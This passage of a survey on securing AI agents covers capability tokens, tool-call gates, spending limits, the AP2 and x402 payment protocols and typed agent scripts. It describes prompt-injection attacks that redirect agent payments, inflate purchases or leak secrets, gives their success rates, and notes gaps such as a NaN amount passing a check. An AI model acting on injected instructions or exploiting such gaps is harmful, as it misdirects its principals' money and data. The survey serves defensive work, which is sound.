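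If every check passes, the engine signs a token that lists the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and number of calls. A separate gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token is still valid, belongs to this agent and matches the requested action and resource. The call reaches the tool only if the token passes these checks. The token doesn't list the recipient or the amount, so the software that carries the request must send the arguments the engine approved. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao include that software among the parts they trust.

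An agent can delegate a token within its session. The child token keeps the same action and resource, its expiry time and number of calls can't exceed the parent's, and its remaining delegation depth must be lower. These rules limit each child token separately. Unless the children's calls also count against the parent's budget, an agent with five calls could give five to each of several workers.

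AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 percent whenever the engine refuses a request. After three refusals in a row, the agent loses all its permissions. The banking example requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would block payments. Each normal action closes only 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 of them to get back to 0.8. An attacker could therefore disrupt the company by sending an email that provokes one forbidden request.

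Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system with two OpenAI models on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a similar benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Loss of completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
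| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the attacks that still succeeded only required the agent to write a certain reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a field not marked as untrusted. Both models worked behind the same kind of boundary, so the zeros for GPT-5.4 probably mean that it resisted attacks that worked on GPT-4o, and don't show that the gaps in the boundary were closed. Each figure comes from one run, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence.

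The guarantee is that a call reaches a tool only if it satisfies the policy. This is narrower than the test results and doesn't depend on them. The guarantee assumes that the policy engine, gateway, signing keys and connecting software work correctly, that the agent has no other route to the tools, and that a person has marked the right sources as trusted.

### When offering a tool authorises every call

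Common software for building agents doesn't make such checks by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of the agent frameworks LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examined whether anything checks the specific values in a model's request before the tool runs.

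LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes the arguments on. The Stripe toolkit lets a developer choose which actions to offer and restrict the API key they use, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. In all three, offering a tool amounts to authorising every well-formed call to it. The "capability gates" of the title are these lists of tools, not capabilities in Hardy's sense. An attacker's account number has the right form, so it passes, just as the name of the billing file did at Tymshare.

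Developers can add their own checks, and Mellafe Zuvic did not examine what Stripe's remote servers do. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells agent security, reached a similar conclusion about the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They also found that MCP's rules tie each token to a particular server but don't narrow permission when one agent delegates to another.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a short program that checks each call against rules written by the operator. It refuses the call unless all of these conditions hold:

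- The tool is on the operator's list.
- Each restricted argument, such as a bank account, has an approved value.
- Any amount of money is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
- Any call that must not run twice has an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat.

An error in the check also counts as a refusal, so the gate is fail-closed. The rules must never come from a model, even indirectly, because an email containing injected instructions could otherwise add the attacker's account to the approved list.

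In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain's normal code changed the payout account to one the attacker controlled. ScopeGate blocked the identical call, all 48 prepared attempts to bypass the gate, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a language model that received the reason for each block and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. These numbers are small, but the gate is deterministic, so reading its code gives better evidence than counting blocked calls.

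Even short code can hide a mistake, though. An earlier version let through a payment whose amount was "NaN", the value computers use for "not a number". Any comparison with NaN is false, so checking whether the amount was above the ceiling didn't block the payment. The current version accepts a payment only if its amount is in range.

### Where capabilities stop helping

Outside services often decide how finely a company can divide its permissions. Many use OAuth, a standard for giving software access to an account. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, notes that only the server that issues an OAuth token can narrow it. If an email provider offers only a token to "read and send all mail", a company that wants to give an agent less access has to keep the token in its own gateway and give the agent a narrower reference to the gateway. The provider doesn't enforce the narrower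 limit, so anyone who steals the original token gets full access.

A permission that looks precise can be almost meaningless if it covers a general tool. A shell runs any command, so an agent with a reference to one can do everything the shell's account can do. In *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock warns that checking tool calls achieves nothing if the agent can also open its own connection to the internet. Silverlock adds a second check at the network that limits which addresses the agent's programs can contact. This check can usually read the destination of encrypted traffic but not its contents.

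Capabilities also let an agent do harm with access it properly holds. Suppose the invoice agent may read the company's payment history and email its suppliers. If one of those suppliers is the attacker, the agent can send it the history without exceeding its permissions. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent such leaks if it ignores the content and quantity of what it passes and the attacker can observe a permitted destination. Such a monitor cannot distinguish an ordinary receipt from one containing secrets, so it must allow both or refuse both. In a study of 90 conversations, their monitor cut the leakage rate from 84 percent to 20 percent, and the agents still completed every task.

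Perhaps the hardest practical problem is deciding what to grant. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that nobody can list an agent's tool calls in advance. For example, an invoice may refer to a purchase order in a folder that the company didn't think to include. *CAPMAS* considers it intractable to find the exact minimum permissions for any plain-language request, because no finite list of permissions can capture every variation in what people ask for.

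Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a model writes the rules for each task. The two stopped a similar share of attacks, but GPT-4o agents under attack completed 60 percent of their tasks with Progent and 75 percent with AgentCap. Progent's rules were often too narrow, allowing only the argument values that the model had anticipated.

### Permission for one task at a time

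Silverlock's Agent Access Model addresses this uncertainty by limiting permission to a single task. A person writes a template for each kind of task, such as "reconciliation may read these tables and post to this channel". When a task starts, the system grants only what the template, the person's own permissions and the rules of the resource's owner all allow. These permissions can shrink during the task but never grow. The credential works only with a key that the model never sees, and it expires when the task ends, often within minutes.

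Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. The agent starts with permission to open support cases with the processor, but the system removes that permission before the agent receives the report, which contains sensitive data. A ledger entry contains an instruction to attach the account history to a support case, and when the agent tries to follow it, the system refuses. The agent can still post its result to the finance team, but only as a status and totals in a fixed format with no free text. This is a worked example, not an experiment, and Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak if the format allowed too much or someone compromised the finance channel.

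A short lifetime helps most against stolen credentials but does little against misuse during the task, since a prompt-injected agent needs only seconds to make a payment. Removing permissions as the agent reads sensitive or untrusted material addresses that problem, but it can also block legitimate work. David C recommends a strict version, in which a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's privileges. The invoice agent would then lose the ability to pay as soon as it opened an email from a supplier, so the company would have to split the work so that the part that reads emails cannot pay.

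Someone also has to write and revise the templates. Silverlock proposes using logs to find permissions that tasks never use and refusals that repeatedly stop legitimate work, with a person approving each change. Repeated refusals don't prove a real need, because an attacker could cause them. An approved change applies only to later tasks, so if the invoice agent needs that missing purchase order, it has to stop and someone has to authorise a new task.

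Shared agents remain an unsolved problem. Suppose two managers use the same agent, but only one may see revenue figures. If the agent uses what it read for that manager to answer the other, it leaks the figures. Silverlock's model avoids this by running a separate agent for each person or by granting only the permissions that everyone has in common, but either choice makes a shared agent less useful.

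## Transaction limits: caps on spending and on rates of action

A capability determines which account the invoice agent can pay from, but the agent can use it again and again unless something counts the payments. Counting suits money particularly well. If the company has paid S dollars this month and pays another *a*, the new total is

S_next = S + a

The payment service can keep its total spending within the budget B by allowing a payment a only if a > 0 and S + a ≤ B, where S is the amount already spent. This check is enough because the new total is exactly S + a, whereas the car's braking model needed a measured deceleration and a margin for wet roads. The check requires a > 0 because a payment of −$1,000 would free up $1,000 of budget. Programmers usually store amounts in whole cents because binary fractions can't represent most decimal amounts exactly.

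Accountants have long relied on a related rule in double-entry bookkeeping, where they record each transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. If total debits and total credits differ, someone has made a mistake. Digital-currency ledgers build a similar rule into software. A transfer subtracts an amount from one balance and adds the same amount to another, so it never changes the total amount of money. Only special operations, such as issuing new coins, can change the total. The ledger also refuses any transfer that would make the sender's balance negative.

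Conservation prevents money from appearing or vanishing, but it doesn't prevent theft. If the invoice agent pays a thief $400, the company's books still balance. A budget is a separate rule that limits how much may leave the company's account, and it can fail even when every individual check is correct.

### Three ways to overspend

A cap of $500 per payment with no cap on the total allows $50,000 in 100 payments. A monthly cap prevents this if it covers all payees together. Dakota, a company whose payment interface lets agents spend under mandates, keeps both per-payee and overall caps. According to its documentation, a program that reads only the per-payee figures could schedule payments past the overall cap. Dakota also refuses to add a payee to a mandate that has no overall cap, because each new payee would raise the total the agent could spend. With a cap of $1,000 a month per supplier,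 for example, approving five more suppliers would let the agent spend another $5,000 a month, even though nobody had changed the cap.

A limit of $5,000 per calendar month lets the agent pay $5,000 on 31 January and another $5,000 on 1 February. Applying the limit to any 30 consecutive days prevents this, but the service then has to store the date of each payment as well as a total.

The second failure comes from timing. Suppose the company has spent $4,800 and two requests for $200 arrive at once. The service handles each request by reading the total, checking it, making the payment and writing the new total. It reads $4,800 for both requests before recording either payment, so it approves both because 4,800 + 200 ≤ 5,000, and the company spends $5,200 in total. The service then writes $5,000 as the new total both times, so the record shows no violation. The proof that the budget holds depends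 on the service finishing one payment before it starts the next.

The repair is to make the check and the addition atomic, meaning that no other request can read or change the total between them. Since a payment can take time or fail, the service can first reserve the money. Let R be the total of all open reservations. The service then has three operations:

- Reserve *r* dollars: if S + R + r ≤ B, add r to R. Otherwise refuse.
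- Settle a payment that cost *c*, where c ≤ r: subtract r from R and add c to S.
- Release a reservation for a payment that never happened: subtract r from R.

Only the first operation can increase S + R, and it checks the budget before any increase, so S + R never exceeds B. In the example, the first request raises R to $200. The second would bring S + R to $5,200, so the service refuses it.

If the connection to the bank fails during a payment, the service may not know whether the payment went through. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases a reservation only when it is certain that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum. This may waste some of the budget, but spending can't exceed it. Dakota is similarly cautious with scheduled payments, which count against the budget for the period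 in which they fall due.

The third failure arises when an agent delegates. If ten sub-agents each hold a copy of the $5,000 limit, together they can spend $50,000 without any of them breaking it. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10, two agents can each spend 6 and pass their own checks, because neither can see the other's payment. Adding more such checks doesn't help, since none of them includes the total.

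One fix is to route every sub-agent's payments through a single shared counter, but if the counter goes down, a fail-closed service has to stop all payments. The other fix is to divide the budget into quotas that add up to B. Sub-agents can then work independently, but they can't spend each other's unused money. With ten quotas of $500, a sub-agent that has spent $300 can't pay a $250 invoice, even if the other nine have spent nothing.

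*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, includes an experiment that illustrates the trade-off. Three sub-agents each made one call to a language model, with an estimated cost of 31 units and an actual cost of about 23. A budget of 60 covers any one call but not all three, which together cost about 69. Dividing the 60 into three quotas of 20 leaves too little in each for a call, whereas a shared counter with reservations could allow two calls in succession. With a budget of 100, each quota was 33 and all three calls ran.

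### AP2: limits that other parties check

So far, the company's own payment service has enforced the limits. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, lets other parties to a payment check those limits too. It uses mandates, signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2 came out in April 2026 and added purchases with no person present.

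AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Each type has an open form, which sets constraints on future purchases, and a closed form, which approves one specific purchase. The protocol is designed for shopping, but a supplier could act as the merchant and present its invoice as the checkout. An autonomous payment would then work as follows:

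1. The agent drafts open mandates with limits such as $500 per payment and $5,000 in total.
2. A trusted surface, which is an interface with no language model in it, shows the drafts to a person for approval and obtains the signature. The mandates include the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use them.
3. The supplier sends a signed checkout with the exact items and price.
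4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document.
5. The credential provider, which holds the company's payment details, checks the payment mandate against the limits. Only then does it release a credential for the payment. The card network may check the mandate too.
6. The supplier checks the checkout mandate and its constraints, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout.

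If a person is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. With or without a person present, ordinary code has to do the checking, even if a party also uses a language model.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the payment constraints, including these five.

| Constraint | Condition for approval | Requires a record of earlier payments? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The amount is between a minimum and a maximum | No |
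| Allowed payees | The payee is on the list | No |
| Execution date | The payment date is within a set period | No |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within the limit | Yes |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate is within the maximum | Yes |

To enforce a budget, the system checks that S + a ≤ B, where S is the total spent so far, a is the proposed spending and B is the budget, and then adds a to S. The check and the addition must happen in a single atomic update, and every party that checks the budget must use the same total.

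A spending cap also needs unambiguous units. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, and a sample mandate gives $200 as 20000. But the example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which appears to be in dollars. If one party writes a $500 limit as 50000 cents and another reads it as dollars, the agent can spend a hundred times the intended amount.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model as a potential attacker. It aims to limit the damage, and argues that checking the constraints keeps the worst-case loss "strictly bounded" even if an agent makes a bad purchase.

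How well that holds depends partly on who prevents a mandate from being used twice. Suppose the company signs an open mandate for a single purchase of up to $500. AP2 forbids the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, the part that the language model controls, from signing a second purchase under the same mandate unless it has received a rejection of the first. The model must not be able to tamper with the rejection, but the duty not to sign again still falls on the part of the agent that an attacker can manipulate. The payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but the protocol doesn't require them to. If an injected instruction gets the agent to sign again and none of them rejects the purchase, the agent could spend $500 several times over. A budget constraint gives better protection because the credential provider must evaluate it. Aviv and colleagues include this kind of reuse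 among 48 threats to AP2 and rate it as more severe when several agents can use the same mandate at once.

### What the tests of AP2 found

In *Whispers of Wealth*, an early test, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the first version of AP2, and asked it to find outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, it never put an irrelevant product first. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six the choice clearly contradicted the request. In another ten trials, a malicious user twice got the agent to reveal data from someone else's account. The mandates remained valid throughout. One task and one model are too few to estimate how often such attacks would work elsewhere, but the results show that a correctly signed purchase can be for the wrong product.

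Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran larger tests on the unmodified code of version 0.2. They used the small Gemini model that AP2's sample agents use by default, and that model's successor. Text from a malicious merchant led the agent to look up another user's payment methods in 90 percent of 50 trials, to build a cart that didn't match the merchant's listing in 56 percent of 50, and to choose a more expensive product in 73 percent of 90. The researchers had improved the malicious text over several rounds, so these rates apply to a prepared attacker.

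They also found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with a person present creates mandates with no constraints. An empty list can't produce violations, so the mechanism meant to limit losses has no limit to enforce. The person still has to approve the cart, but someone who trusts the agent may not check the cart closely. AP2's other sample agent, for autonomous purchases, sets a list of payees and an amount range. Louck and colleagues applied these two constraints to attacks that had succeeded against 27 models.

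| Effect of the merchant's text | Successful attacks | Effect of the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to a different account | 634 | The payee list stops all of them |
| Price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the original price stops all of them |
| Cart contains an extra item, with no change in the total | 597 | The ceiling stops none of them |
| Agent chooses a more expensive product | 567 | A tight ceiling stops all of them, but a generous one doesn't |

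Comparing the cart with the merchant's listing catches the extra items, but not a real product at its listed price when the agent should have chosen a cheaper one. The structural checks that Louck and colleagues designed rejected none of 68 such carts.

For these cases, Louck and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest match. The rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product. The other eight requests stated a budget, which the rule treats as permission to spend up to that amount. The researchers argue that stating a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. That seems too optimistic, because a manipulated choice within the budget wouldn't trigger a prompt either.

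The attack on product choice succeeded 23 to 73 percent of the time across seventeen Google models, 41 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 1 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 often declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand or checked its availability with the merchant.

A limit can also be wrong before anyone signs it. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this with a user who wants a camera for no more than $50. Under the merchant's terms, the purchase may require authorisation for up to $80, and the agent drafts a mandate for $80 with no restriction on the payee. The user approves it, taking the extra $30 as a margin for checkout. When the merchant charges $80, every check passes because the amount is within the signed limit. Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and reject any maximum above the user's stated limit.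 They demonstrated the failure on a system they had built themselves because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available.

### x402 and the gap between mandates and wallets

Coinbase's x402 protocol handles small automatic payments for web resources such as data. A server answers a request with a price, and the client signs an authorisation for that amount. An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the authorisation to a blockchain. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that x402 had processed about 130 million transactions by May 2026.

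Their analysis and that of Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, trace several failures to assumptions that didn't hold:

- Some servers assume that a payment is final once the facilitator has verified it. The payment can still fail after the server has delivered. Li and colleagues prove that if a server waits for k blocks of confirmation and the facilitator is honest, the chance of an unpaid delivery is no greater than the chance that the blockchain reverses k blocks.
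- Some servers assume that each authorisation arrives only once. One live service delivered 248 times for a single payment. The cause resembles the two $200 requests, and the repair is for the server to record the payment as used, atomically, before it delivers.
- Some servers assume that the signature identifies what the client is buying. Ling and colleagues found that it covers the payee and the amount but not the resource, so a payment for one item can be accepted for another at the same price.
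- Under one pricing scheme, a server assumes that an authorised maximum will still be available when it collects the money. Ling and colleagues argue that it should start costly work only after the payment is confirmed or the money is locked, which is what a reservation does.

These failures mostly hurt sellers. Buyers face a different problem when a mandate contains limits that the payment system doesn't check. A card issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry date before any money moves, but a digital currency's token contract (the program that keeps the balances) checks only the fields that the wallet signed. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the mandate and those fields the authority gap.

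Researchers tested twelve ways of authorising a payment against nine kinds of violation, using local copies of deployed contract code and 300 random mandates for each combination. When the wallet had granted an unlimited allowance, the designated spender could always take more than the mandate allowed. The form of authorisation that x402 mainly uses fixed the payee and the amount, but anyone holding the signature could submit it. Of 26,653 authorisations sampled from one blockchain between May and November 2026, 98.7 percent used this form. Someone who intercepts such a signature can't redirect the money, but can delay the payment or make the intended facilitator's attempt fail.

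To fix this, You and colleagues wrote a small contract called MandateLock. The wallet signs a fingerprint of the whole mandate, and the contract forwards the money only if the details match it. In tests, it rejected all 10,800 altered mandates. They also prove that it enforces the signed mandate, provided the software that creates the signature is trustworthy and the currency's code behaves as expected. But the wallet they tested showed the contract's address on its approval screen in place of the merchant's, which makes the payment harder for a person to check. The proof also covers only single payments of an exact amount, so a monthly budget would still need a counter elsewhere.

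A broader study used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a model of a protocol or proves that there are none. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, modelled AP2, x402 and two other protocols. They let the agent take any action the protocol permits, and they assumed that attackers could control the network but not forge signatures. Many of the properties they checked have this form, for every transaction γ and time i:

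Effect(γ) at time i ⇒ Requirements(γ) at some earlier time j < i

A rule can require, for example, that someone pay for an item before a server delivers it. This rule alone would let one payment justify two deliveries, so a separate rule must limit each payment to a single use. Across 86 cases, Jiang and colleagues reproduced 46 that were known or served to calibrate their method, and found 40 new inconsistencies. For each violation they kept, they added the missing condition to the model and verified that the property then held. They confirmed ten representative findings with code, software schemas or executable traces. The findings concern models of the specifications, so a particular product may have extra checks that prevent the problem.

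### Harm that has no price

A budget large enough for the company's legitimate spending also lets the agent misspend that amount, even if the limit is perfectly enforced. If the company normally pays its suppliers $4,500 a month, a $5,000 limit won't stop the agent from sending the same $4,500 to the wrong people. A list of approved payees reduces that risk, but the agent can still order the wrong printer from an approved supplier. An attacker could also use up the month's budget with ten false payments of $500, and the payment service would then refuse every genuine invoice.

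Other harms, such as a leaked file, don't appear in a spending total. The company could limit the number of actions instead. If the agent can take at most n actions of some kind, and each can do at most h of harm, the total harm from those actions is at most n × h. For example, ten payments of up to $500 each can total at most $5,000. Limiting the number of other actions bounds the harm in this way only if the harm from a single action also has a maximum.

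A cap on computing time also limits spending, because an agent stuck in a loop wastes money roughly in proportion to how long it runs. *Agent libOS* limits model calls, processor time and the amount of data read or written, and it counts each sub-agent's use against the limits of the agents above it. These limits control how much permitted work an agent can do, but they don't determine which work to permit.

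Rate limits only partly protect against harmful deletions. If an agent can delete five files a day and someone checks the folder every week, it can delete at most 35 files before anyone notices. That may be tolerable if the files are about equally valuable and the company has copies, but the five files deleted on the first day could be the most important ones. The limit also has to count files rather than tool calls, because one call can delete a whole folder. It has to count overwriting too, since an agent can destroy an invoice by replacing it with a blank page.

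Counting emails gives much weaker protection. A limit of twenty a day restricts how many suppliers the agent can annoy, but it would also interrupt an agent with forty legitimate receipts to send at the end of the month. It doesn't limit how much data the agent can leak, because one email can carry the entire customer list. Limiting the size of each message would make it harder to send large files, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending the company's bank password, which might be only twelve characters long.

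## Type systems: rejecting an unsafe program before it runs

A payment cap checks each request as it arrives, so it can't undo what the agent did before a blocked request. Suppose the invoice agent pays forty suppliers and then tries to copy the company's bank statement into a folder that outsiders can read. A gate on tool calls can block the copy, but the payments have already gone out. If the agent writes the whole job as a program instead of making one call at a time, a checker can examine every line and reject the program before any payment is made.

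Compilers already use type systems to reject unsafe programs before they run. A type system's rules assign each expression a type, such as number, text or invoice, and the compiler rejects any program that breaks the rules. It also rejects some harmless programs, such as a script whose only line that breaks the rules is in a branch that never runs.

### What a type system proves

Write e : τ for "expression e has type τ" and e → e′ for one step in running it. A type system is sound if two theorems hold:

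- Preservation: if e : τ and e → e′, then e′ : τ.
- Progress: if e : τ, then either e is a finished value or e → e′ for some e′.

Progress means that a program with a type has either finished or can take a step. Preservation means that the program still has that type after the step, so both properties apply again. The program therefore never gets stuck at an operation that makes no sense, such as adding a folder to a payment. A language designer can turn this into a security guarantee by writing the typing rules so that a forbidden operation has no type.

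The theorems need to be proved only once for a language, and they then cover every program its compiler accepts, on every input, whoever or whatever wrote the program. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves both theorems for a language designed for agents, in which a program may also end with an error.

An agent rarely writes all the code for a job at once, because it has to read some results before it can decide what to do next. A session is usually a series of scripts, and the compiler checks each one when the agent submits it. If the compiler rejects the third script, the effects of the first two remain.

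### Effect types

Ordinary types describe what goes into a function and what comes out, but not whether the function also sends an email along the way. An effect type adds this information:

payInvoice : Invoice → Receipt ! {Bank.pay, Folder.add}

The set after the exclamation mark lists the operations the function may request, and the compiler works it out from the code. When one piece of code runs after another, their sets combine. An `if` combines the sets of both branches, because either may run. Calling a function adds that function's set, so a payment made three calls down still appears in the top function's type. The company could require the part of the agent that reads supplier emails to have the type Email → Invoice ! {Mail.read}, and the compiler would reject any version that could also make a payment.

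These sets don't record how often something happens. {Bank.pay} describes a function that makes one payment and a function that makes a hundred.

### Resource types and the Move language

A linear type restricts how often a program can use a value. The program must use the value exactly once, so it can neither copy the value nor lose it. Move, a language first developed for the Libra blockchain, uses this idea to represent money. Blackshear, Dill and colleagues (2020), in *Resources*, describe how it works. When a program assigns a coin to a new variable, the old variable becomes unusable. Move therefore rejects a program that does any of the following:

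- copies a coin
- gives the same coin away twice
- overwrites a variable that still holds a coin
- ends a procedure while a coin is still in one of its local variables.

Only the module that declares the coin type can create or destroy coins. The combined result is resource safety, which means that no coin appears or disappears during a transaction unless the coin module creates or destroys it. If a transaction fails halfway, Move restores the earlier state, so a crash can't lose a coin either. Blackshear and colleagues call resource safety "analogous to conservation of mass in the physical world". Their proof covers an interpreter that makes the checks while the program runs. In practice, a verifier makes most of them when the program loads, so the interpreter can skip them. The verifier works on compiled code because an attacker could write that code directly, without the official compiler.

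A simple bank illustrates the difference from ordinary numbers. In Solidity, the main language of the Ethereum blockchain, a bank might record what it owes each customer as an integer in a table. To handle a withdrawal, it sends the money and then sets the integer to zero. Sending money can run the customer's code, which can request another withdrawal before the bank changes the integer. Blackshear and colleagues report that an attack of this kind on a fund called the DAO stole more than $60 million. In Move, the customer holds a credit, and the withdrawal procedure takes and destroys it before paying out, so the customer has no credit left to make a second request.

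The invoice company could represent a manager's approval in the same way. If the payment function consumes one approval each time it runs, the agent can't pay twice on a single approval. AP2 relies partly on the agent to avoid this kind of reuse.

Resource safety protects the coin as an object but not the number inside it. *Robust Safety for Move* (Patrignani and Blackshear, 2021) gives an example of a coin module that passes all of Move's type checks. The values of all coins should add up to the recorded supply, but one function returns a writable reference to a coin's value, and an attacker uses it to add 1,000. Patrignani and Blackshear built a tool that flags functions that return such references. More than 99 percent of the real modules they analysed passed, and the warnings about the rest were false alarms.

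### TACIT, step by step

Move protects assets inside its own system. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which was built at EPFL for agents that work with ordinary files, networks and programs. The agent writes short scripts in Scala, a general-purpose language, and sends them to a server, which compiles each script and runs it only if it passes the compiler's checks. Scripts can reach the outside world only through a small library. The design treats the model that writes the scripts as untrusted and allows for the possibility that it is actively cooperating with an attacker.

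TACIT starts from capabilities and adds a record, in each value's type, of the ones that the value can reach. Scala calls this the capture set. If `f` is a file, a function that takes some text and writes it to `f` has this type:

`String ->{f} Unit`

`Unit` means the function returns nothing useful. A function with an empty capture set is pure, and its type has a plain arrow, as in `String -> Unit`. A pure function can calculate with its input, but it cannot write a file, contact a server or print.

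The library uses purity to protect secrets. When a script reads a file from a folder the company has marked as classified, it gets the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The script can't take the text out. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the text and wraps the result again. `map` accepts only pure functions.

Suppose the company marks the invoice folder as classified. This script, which summarises an invoice for the user, passes:

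```scala
requestFileSystem("/company") {
  val invoice = readClassified("/company/invoices/0412.txt")
  val summary = chat(invoice.map(text => s"Who is owed how much? $text"))
  println(summary)
}
```

The function inside `map` only builds a longer piece of text. `chat` sends it to a second language model, which runs locally and which the company trusts with its secrets. The answer comes back wrapped. The compiler rejects this script, which tries to copy the invoice to a public page:

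```scala
requestFileSystem("/company") {
  val invoice = readClassified("/company/invoices/0412.txt")
  val page = access("/company/public/page.txt")
  invoice.map { text => page.write(text) }
}
```

The function inside `map` uses `page`, so its type is `String ->{page} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The agent gets an error message identifying `page` as the capability that caused the mismatch, and the invoice stays where it was.

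Both scripts work inside a `requestFileSystem` block, which grants access to one directory and withdraws it when the block ends. A script might try to keep the access by returning a function that opens a file later. That function's capture set would have to include the file system, but the block's result type can't refer to it, so the compiler rejects the script. Network access and permission to run commands work the same way, each with its own list of allowed hosts or commands. The types don't catch a request for a path outside the directory, so the library refuses it at run time.

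Full Scala has features that let a script hide what a value can reach. A type cast, for example, tells the compiler to treat a value as having another type, and reflection lets a program inspect and call code by name while it runs. TACIT compiles every script in safe mode, a restricted form of Scala that bans unchecked casts, reflection, and any library code that hasn't been declared safe.

The last part is the output, which `println` writes to two channels, one that the agent reads and one that only the user sees. Both carry the same text for ordinary values, but for the summary in the accepted script, the user sees the supplier and the amount while the agent sees `Classified(****)`. The wrapper persists from one script to the next, so the agent can keep working on the summary in a later turn without reading it.

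### How TACIT performed

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak secrets into their output by giving them a software project with a folder of passwords, keys and confidential documents. They combined each of twelve ordinary tasks with ten different injected instructions, which made 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text.

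| Model | No leak, wrapped | No leak, plain text | Tasks completed, wrapped | Tasks completed, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The completion figures cover only the 120 trials with ordinary tasks. Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in response to two of the 11 malicious requests and never because of an injection. MiniMax leaked secrets in response to eight of the 11 and in three of the injection trials. Claude's completion rate with plain text may be lower because the test limited time and turns, and because Claude often stopped to warn the user when it detected an injection.

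The trial count alone is weak evidence for the 100 percent figure, because a system that leaked 2 percent of the time would still have a 7 percent chance of passing 131 trials without a leak. Better evidence is that the compiler rejected the leaking scripts for the reason the design predicts. The plain-text runs show how much protection came from the models' training, and that this protection varied between models.

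Other tests examined whether writing typed programs makes agents worse at their tasks. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software problems.

| Benchmark | Model | Solved with ordinary tool calls | Solved with typed Scala | Scripts that needed a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 1.58% |
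| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.43% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 7.93% |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% | 0.32% |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% | 0.33% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% | 1.57% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% | Not reported |

When a script failed to compile, the agent usually fixed it in one or two attempts. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains on τ²-bench to clearer data formats and useful error messages. The baseline agents made individual tool calls instead of writing code, so the comparison can't separate the effect of types from the effect of writing code. It suggests that the typed version has little downside on tasks like these.

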